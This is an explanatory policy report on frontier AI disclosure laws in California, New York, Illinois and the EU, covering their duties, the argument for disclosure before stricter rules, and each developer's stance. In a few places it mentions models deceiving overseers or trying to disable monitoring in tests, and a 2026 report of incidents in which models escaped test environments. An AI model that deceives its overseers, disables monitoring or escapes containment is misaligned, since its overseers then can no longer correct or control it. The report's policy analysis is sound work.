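# AI developers' support for safety disclosure laws, and what those laws told governments

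## What disclosure rules require of AI developers

A disclosure rule legally requires an AI developer to publish its safety practices or to report risks and incidents to government. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. From 2025, several frontier developers backed such laws. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that disclosure was no longer enough, and by September OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had taken a similar position. They asked for mandatory testing or independent assessment. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what governments learned only because the law required disclosure.

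A government that wants to know what a frontier model can do mostly has to ask the company that built it. The company holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that turn inputs into outputs. It also runs most of the tests, and its staff may use a model for some time before anyone outside does. Even the amount of computing used in training is hard to establish from outside. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, also needs developers' consent to get access.

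*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for evidence, they may leave the public exposed. California responded by making companies produce the evidence. Developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. The report is a sympathetic account from people close to the policy. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives the disclosures, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

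### From promises to statutes

Developers first gave governments this kind of information under voluntary commitments, which carried no penalty if broken. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks with government and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

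AI developers had a federal reporting duty for about fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they trained the model and protected its weights, and give the results of adversarial safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

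California's legislature had meanwhile passed a more demanding bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models above the same 10^26 threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering the setting in which people used them, so it would miss smaller models in dangerous settings and give the public a false sense of security.

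Newsom then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audit and the bar on release, leaving developers to decide whether to release their models. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm briefing, traces key elements of the act to the working group's report and gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

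### The duties in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases developers' obligations on training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one intending to use that much computing power. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and must meet considerably more requirements.

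Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
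- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that gives bad medical advice or discriminates between job applicants may do a lot of harm without coming near this definition.

The central document is the framework, which only large frontier developers must write and publish on their websites. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The act leaves the content to the company, so a developer may choose cautious or lax thresholds, and may loosen them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must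 comply with whichever version is in force, and failing to do so is itself a violation. This requirement goes further beyond disclosure than any other part of SB 53, because it turns a company's stated policy into a legal obligation.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, can serve as the transparency report, so for developers that already publish system cards, the requirement mostly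 makes an existing practice compulsory.

The requirement applies when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model. For models that stay inside the company, the act has a separate and much less public reporting process. Large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

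Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The statute gives a short list of such incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the Cal OES form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it arose from internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

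Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The act has no matching provision for internal-use summaries and requires Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Starting in January 2027, legislators will get an anonymised annual digest of incidents, but no comparable digest of internal-use risk.

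Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not require them to give that text to Cal OES, and it does not empower Cal OES to test models. It therefore provides for less verification than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests.

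The state can also learn about risks from employees. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

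The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bars large ones from misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue is too small to count as large, so it would break the law by concealing an incident but face no civil penalty under the act.

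### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied much of this text, including its definitions. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment defined large developers by revenue, using California's threshold, instead of by computing power. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

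New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in some ways that favour the regulator. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, and may share those summaries with other government bodies. It can also write rules that require further reporting, including rules that make developers submit the frameworks themselves. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and they pay the cost of administration. However, the Act has no whistleblower section.

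If Congress or a federal agency created an equivalent reporting standard, state agencies in California and New York could accept compliance with it in place of a state incident report. New York would still require a copy of the federal report, but California could receive no report.

Illinois acted last, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (ISACo, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's framework and whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement, and adds a yearly independent audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

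The European Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign the code. Its safety chapter concerns providers of models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test.

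*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give their unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. No American state asks for this estimate. Signatories must also reassess the framework when serious incidents or near misses (failures that stopped short of serious harm) suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

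Before a model goes on the market, the AI Office receives a full report on its risks and safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish only high-level summaries of the framework and model report, when that is necessary to reduce risk, with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer than others. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary with the harm and include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

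The table compares the rules. The Illinois penalties come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
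| What is public | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report; list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements | As New York, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries; contact details in disclosure statements | As New York | Unredacted framework; full model report; incident reports |
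| Reporting deadlines | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Internal use: every three months or another schedule | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Internal use: every three months or an agreed schedule | As New York | Incidents: 2 to 15 days by type of harm. Framework: five business days after confirmation. Model report: before market release |
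| Maximum penalties | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only. $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | As New York | None in the Code; AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

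### A worked example

Suppose that Tarnfield, an invented company with staff in California, New York and Illinois, took in $600 million in 2026. In February 2027 it starts to train its first frontier model, which will use 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its engineers begin to use the finished model in June, and customers get it on 1 October. Because the revenue test looks at the preceding calendar year, Tarnfield is a large frontier developer from the day training begins. Under the three state laws it would owe the following:

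- In February, Tarnfield publishes a framework on its website for California and New York. It files disclosure statements with the New York office and with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pays its share of their costs. It tells the relevant staff about their whistleblower rights and opens an anonymous channel.
- From June, it sends summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to Cal OES and to the New York and Illinois agencies, normally every three months. It need not publish anything about the model itself.
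- By 1 October, it publishes a transparency report with the basic facts and the risk summaries. A single system card can satisfy all three states, though Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format. Tarnfield does not have to file the report with anyone.
- If it discovers a critical safety incident on 20 October, it reports to the New York office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General within 72 hours. Cal OES must have its report by 4 November.
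- From January 2028, it must publish a framework under Illinois law as well and hire an auditor. By February it must have reviewed its original framework, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

If Tarnfield also sells the model in the European Union and has signed the Code, the AI Office gets more information earlier. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10^25 threshold. It then has four weeks to confirm its framework, which must be ready at least two weeks before the European launch. It must send the unredacted text within five business days of that confirmation and the full model report before the launch.

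Small changes to the facts would greatly change the American result. If Tarnfield kept the model for its own engineers, no state would require a transparency report, and officials would depend on the confidential summaries unless they learned more from an incident or a whistleblower. If Tarnfield had earned $400 million in 2026, it would not have to produce a framework, a disclosure statement or internal-use summaries for the same model, and its transparency report could leave out catastrophic risk.

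## The argument for requiring disclosure first

Apart from Illinois, the American states with disclosure laws make developers explain how they manage risk but do not make anyone check the explanation. A legislator who takes catastrophic risk seriously might find that a strange place to start. The people who argued for it mostly agreed that disclosure would not make a dangerous model safe. They thought that legislators knew too little to write good safety rules, and that disclosure was a cheap way to find out more. Their case has five premises:

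1. Developers know much more than governments about what frontier models can do and how they fail.
2. Between 2023 and 2025, nobody could say with confidence what form the gravest risks would take or how to test for them.
3. Detailed safety rules written in those years might have created a lot of work and still missed the risks that mattered most.
4. A duty to disclose costs developers little, because they already do most of the work, and it produces evidence about the risks.
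5. Once the risks are clearer, legislators can use that evidence to write precise rules.

The conclusion is that governments should require disclosure first and decide about stricter rules once they have seen the evidence. This conclusion concerns the order of regulation, so someone can accept it and still expect governments to need mandatory testing later.

### The California Report

Much of this reasoning comes from the working group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an international assessment by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts used "evidence dilemma" to mean the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late to respond.

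The same assessment reported clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. Evidence about AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems was growing, but experts disagreed about what it meant. Some thought such harms were decades away, and others thought they could come within months.

The working group answered that governments could act early to get the evidence. If developers had to publish their safety practices, for example, officials could better judge whether a risk needed further rules.

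The working group's best evidence that companies will not always volunteer what they know came from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Some commenters on a draft objected that AI developers had been far more open than these firms, and the working group said it was not attributing the same motives to AI developers.

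Tobacco is an awkward precedent for a law that relies on publication, though. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, but the industry confused the public for years afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues drew this lesson themselves, writing that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

This is why the working group wanted government to "trust but verify". Besides disclosure, it favoured third-party risk assessment, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also saw that developers can disclose only what they have found, and with a technology this new they will have missed things.

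### Why detailed rules might have missed the risks

In June 2026, when Anthropic was already asking for stricter regulation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had wanted disclosure before detailed rules. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or cause great harm by acting on its own, but it did not know exactly how these risks would appear, how best to test for them or what would reduce them. Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

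His evidence was Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. He wrote that if a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

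The 95% figure looks like an illustration, and Amodei gave no examples that an outsider could check. His company would also have had to comply with any stricter rules. But the California working group, which had no such stake, thought methods for evaluating models were "nascent and ad hoc". Lawmakers who required particular tests in 2024 would have had to choose from those methods.

Some risks were less uncertain than others. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues cited both disclosures. By the time California passed SB 53 that September, legislators could probably have written a narrow rule about testing for biological risk. The evidence on loss of control was harder to interpret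 because it came largely from artificial tests in which models deceived their overseers or tried to disable monitoring.

Amodei also gave a political reason, which was that most policymakers were unwilling to do much, so measures such as disclosure laws "felt like all that was possible". Someone could support disclosure for that reason while believing that good safety rules could already be written. Support for these laws therefore does not show how many people accepted the argument about uncertainty.

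### Anthropic's proposal of July 2025

Three weeks after the California Report came out, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a template for disclosure rules that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. The rules would cover only the largest developers, which lawmakers would identify by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue and research spending. Anthropic suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue.

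Under the proposal, a covered developer would have to:

- write a "secure development framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harm from models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions;
- publish the framework, with redactions for sensitive information, and certify that it was following it;
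- publish a system card when it released a model, and update the card if it substantially revised the model;
- tell the truth about its compliance, because lying about it would break the law.

The ban on lying was also a way to protect whistleblowers. Many existing whistleblower laws cover only people who report illegal conduct. If a false claim of compliance were illegal, those laws would protect an employee who exposed one.

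Anthropic's list contained no duty to report incidents and no outside check on the framework. The company called the measures it did list "interim steps" because it expected work on agreed safety standards and evaluation methods to take months or years. Until then it opposed rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Published frameworks and system cards could meanwhile help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. In the announcement, Anthropic did not say what evidence would justify stricter rules or when to review the question.

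Amodei had recently used the same pace of change to argue against a Senate provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Writing in the *New York Times* in June 2025, he said he thought that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). In his view, AI was moving too fast for detailed standards or a decade of inaction, but governments could require disclosure straight away.

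### Why voluntary disclosure might not last

Anthropic and several of its competitors already published safety frameworks and system cards. When it endorsed SB 53 in September, Anthropic (2025) argued that a law was still needed because, as models became more powerful, developers could have growing reasons to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A company that publishes an alarming test result may lose customers or attract regulators, while a competitor that withholds its results avoids both. If the law requires every large developer to publish, none of them gains by stopping. Anthropic had also said in July that a legal duty would prevent developers from withdrawing their disclosures later.

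Some evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure can shrink. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they publish, gives an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. However, the index covers much more than catastrophic risk, including where companies get their training data, and the lower average does not show that competition caused the drop. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the range, and the index infers that they want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. That is a milder problem than the one Anthropic described, although a legal minimum would help with both.

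A disclosure law like SB 53 still lets a developer loosen its safety practices to keep up with a competitor, as long as it does so publicly. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that publicity would discourage this. If companies had to disclose their practices and outsiders verified them, a company that fell behind on safety would attract scrutiny, and developers might compete to be safer. This depends on customers, investors or officials caring enough about differences in safety to act on them.

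### What the argument needs

Disclosure can improve later rules only if the documents contain something officials did not already know. This requirement is in tension with the claim that disclosure places little burden on companies. Anthropic said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. If a company would have published the same system card anyway, the law adds almost no work for the company and gives government almost no new information.

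In a more promising version of this argument, the working group said that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it would cost them little. A law that required them to disclose unpublished findings of this kind could also be informative.

Disclosures had already influenced legislation before SB 53 became law. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that urged Newsom to sign the bill, quoted the working group's finding that frontier companies' "own reporting" showed worrying jumps in capability. The working group had drawn on developers' documents, and its report had then reached the legislature. But the companies had published those documents voluntarily, so the episode supports the idea that disclosure informs policy but doesn't show that requiring it by law adds anything.

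A disclosure law also has to specify in advance what companies must report, so it can miss the important risks, much as a detailed safety rule can. The working group recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields had overwhelmed officials with trivial reports. It wanted agencies to review the list often and suggested giving them the power to expand it.

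California's legislators narrowed the bill before they passed it. According to the California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for weakening safeguards for whistleblowers.

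In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) praised SB 53 as a model for producing evidence but warned that its high bar for incident reports might leave governments less able to address future harms. A year later, Ziosi and her co-authors, including Singer and Phillips-Robins, still wanted California to ensure that government received enough information about serious incidents.

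Disclosure laws also require government staff to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cited an estimate that running mandatory incident reporting would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they thought the benefits would probably be far greater. They also noted that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. Several commenters on their draft doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. Journalists and academics can partly make up for a lack of government expertise by studying public frameworks and system cards. They cannot do the same for confidential reports, which are useful only if the agency has staff who understand them.

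Legislators then have to turn the evidence into law before the risks arrive. The working group noted that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 but American law did not require belts in new cars until 1968. It thought society would have only a fraction of that time with AI. Little more than a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He said requirements for outside audits could return under California's next governor. Four months later, Amodei wrote that the risks had arrived.

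Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in its advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a government might learn from disclosures that a catastrophe was close and still lack the legal authority to respond. Someone who wants disclosure first could accept this and add emergency powers to the first law, since those powers would not require legislators to predict exactly which tests future models should pass.

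### The risk of false confidence

A more hostile objection is that disclosure makes people feel safer than they are. A detailed safety framework looks reassuring whether or not anyone has checked it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that readers may mistake a developer's tests for a guarantee of safety, and they discussed the charge of "transparency washing", or disclosure without any real change in conduct. A disclosure law could delay the stricter rules it was supposed to prepare for if legislators believe it has dealt with the problem.

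Defenders reply that publication lets other people do the checking. Wiener's office argued that SB 53's public documents ensure greater accountability than the EU's private disclosures to a regulator. Bommasani and colleagues expected journalists, researchers and campaigners to use the documents to press for change, as long as government set clear standards and had a plan for acting on what it learned. Even without a disclosure law, developers were already making public claims about safety, and those could create the same false confidence with less legal risk for a company that exaggerated.

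This reply is fairly strong for models the public can use, because outsiders can run their own tests and compare the results with the system card. It is much weaker for models kept inside the company, which outsiders can test only with the developer's consent. SB 53 also leaves out some of the checking the reply depends on. It sets no standard for the contents of a framework, and, as Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits from an earlier version of the bill.

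### How to tell whether it worked

Stricter laws passed after a disclosure law do not alone show that the strategy worked, since accidents, press coverage or lobbying could also produce them. For example, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and expand incident reporting. Supporters of disclosure had hoped for roughly this sequence. But the announcement linked the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, and to fears about companies using AI to build new AI. If officials learned about those things from the press or from voluntary statements, SB 53 may have contributed little.

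The following observations would be better evidence that disclosure had done its job:

- Required documents gave officials facts about a risk that they had not already learned from voluntary publications, federal testing or the press.
- Developers kept publishing results that made them look bad, and their claims mostly survived when outsiders checked them.
- Cal OES learned of serious failures from developers' reports, early enough to respond.
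- Officials did something with the information, such as questioning a developer, warning another agency or bringing an enforcement case.
- Later rules dealt with specific risks that the disclosures had revealed, and took effect before those risks caused a catastrophe.

The case for the strategy would be weaker if officials learned little from the required documents and mostly found out about important failures in other ways. A shortage of incident reports would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that few serious incidents happened, that developers failed to report incidents, or that the legal definition left them out.

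## Which developers backed which rules

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 while California's legislators were still debating it. OpenAI welcomed the law after Governor Newsom signed it, and later counted itself among the law's supporters. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI took fewer public positions on the state laws, although all of them except Meta signed at least part of the EU Code. All of this can pass for support, but some kinds of support are much better evidence than others that a company will accept legal duties:

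- A company can endorse a bill before it passes. This is the strongest evidence, because the company is helping to create duties that it might otherwise escape. It is stronger still if the bill demands things the company does not already do.
- It can accept a law after the governor has signed it. That costs very little, since the law will apply anyway, though it may reassure legislators elsewhere that the company won't fight a copy.
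- It can sign a code to show compliance. Since the AI Act binds non-signatories too, a signature on the EU Code mostly shows how a company prefers to comply.
- It can support parts of a bill. This shows which duties it would accept, but legislators have to vote on the whole text, and the company can praise the parts it likes while hoping that the bill fails.
- It can stay silent while its trade association lobbies. The company may agree with the association, disagree in private or have no settled view, and outsiders cannot tell which.

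The table gives each company's position up to early November 2026. "None found" means that no public statement by the company came to light.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code of Practice | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed before passage, 8 September 2025 | Supported at signing, December 2025 | Endorsed by 27 May 2026, the day it passed | Signed in full; date not found | Proposed disclosure rules, July 2025 |
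| OpenAI | Asked California to accept EU or federal commitments instead, 11 August 2025; welcomed the law after signing, September 2025 | Supported at signing, December 2025 | Endorsed by 27 May 2026, the day it passed | Signed in full by early August 2025 | Preferred federal rules, August 2025; asked for mandatory ones, September 2026 |
| Google | None found; partner of a trade group that opposed it | None found | None found; partner of a trade group that opposed it | Signed in full by early August 2025 | Proposed a new federal body and annual audits, by November 2026 |
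| Microsoft | None found; member of a trade group that opposed it | None found | None found | Signed in full by early August 2025 | Proposed licences and annual transparency reports, 2023 |
| Meta | Called it a step towards balanced regulation, before and after signing, September 2025 | None found | None found | Refused, 18 July 2025 | Proposed giving government early access to models, by November 2026; no position on disclosure found |
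| xAI | None found | None found | None found | Signed the safety chapter only; announced 31 July 2025 | None found |
| Amazon | None found; partner of a trade group that opposed it | None found | None found; partner of a trade group that opposed it | Signed in full by early August 2025 | None found |

### Anthropic from California to Illinois

When Anthropic announced its endorsement of SB 53, KQED described it as the first large AI company to back the bill. Three days later, an Anthropic representative registered the company's support at a committee hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for that hearing, lists more than 50 supporting organisations. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them.

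By then legislators had made the bill much easier for developers to accept. Besides dropping the audits, they had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They had also removed the Attorney General's power to use regulations to change which developers the bill covered. The amended text is dated 5 September, three days before Anthropic's announcement, so the endorsement does not show that the company would have accepted the earlier version.

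Anthropic asked for more than the amended bill contained. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power similar to the one legislators had just taken from the Attorney General. Since the company already published a safety framework and system cards, its main new burdens under SB 53 were the reports to Cal OES and the risk of penalties.

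Anthropic backed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a news report, quotes Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, saying it was significant that two of the country's largest states had passed AI transparency laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that some AI safety advocates thought Hochul's amendments considerably weakened the act. A near copy of California's law would have added few duties for a company already subject to that law, so praise for the New York law at that stage is weak evidence of support for disclosure laws.

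*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes two bills that Illinois legislators were considering in April 2026, which dealt with AI catastrophes in opposite ways. SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it and supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, created an incident reporting system, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3261 therefore went beyond disclosure and could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

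The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315. Its sponsors announced it on 13 May (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*), and the House approved it two weeks later. When Governor Pritzker signed it in July, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said in a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the company was proud to have been "the first AI lab to support this bill". By supporting the bill's yearly audits, Anthropic was asking for a legal check on its own claims, which SB 53 had not required. Three technology trade groups opposed the bill.

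### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

Four weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations, so it could have qualified immediately.

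Taken literally, Lehane's proposal would have left California with very little information of its own. Cal OES would have had no right to see the documents that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office in Brussels. A CAISI agreement could have left the state with even less. Lehane described OpenAI's commitment to CAISI as covering evaluations of capabilities that matter for national security. He did not ask California to require that such an agreement include a published framework or a duty to report incidents, and a developer could have relied on either the agreement or the Code alone.

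Lehane argued that national bodies could do safety testing that a state "simply cannot do", because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He was probably right about the tests, but SB 53 did not ask California to test models, and a state agency can receive a report without being able to repeat the work behind it.

In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer. It compared this danger to the effects of California's 1970 environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. It also urged the state to spare small developers the costs of rules designed for large ones. SB 53 already did this in part, since its duties then applied only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Neither the letter nor the post named the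 bill.

Ten days after the letter, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, was more direct. In *Senate Bill 53* (2025), it told a legislative committee that it opposed the bill, partly because it considered mandatory third-party audits premature. The association's letter lists Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but membership does not show that either company approved the letter. Legislators later removed the audit requirement.

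The final act's option to accept federal incident reporting was a narrow version of what OpenAI had requested, and signing the EU Code does not excuse a developer from any requirement. After Newsom signed the act, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, the part of the law closest to its own proposal. Fortune (2025) reported the statement and noted that the company had not endorsed the bill. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying this path would work "if implemented correctly".

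### How OpenAI came to support the state laws

OpenAI's December statement on New York's law was more favorable. Lehane still preferred a single national standard but told the *New York Times* that the combination of New York and California was "a big step in the right direction", IAPP reported. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was by then praising a law that closely resembled one it already had to follow.

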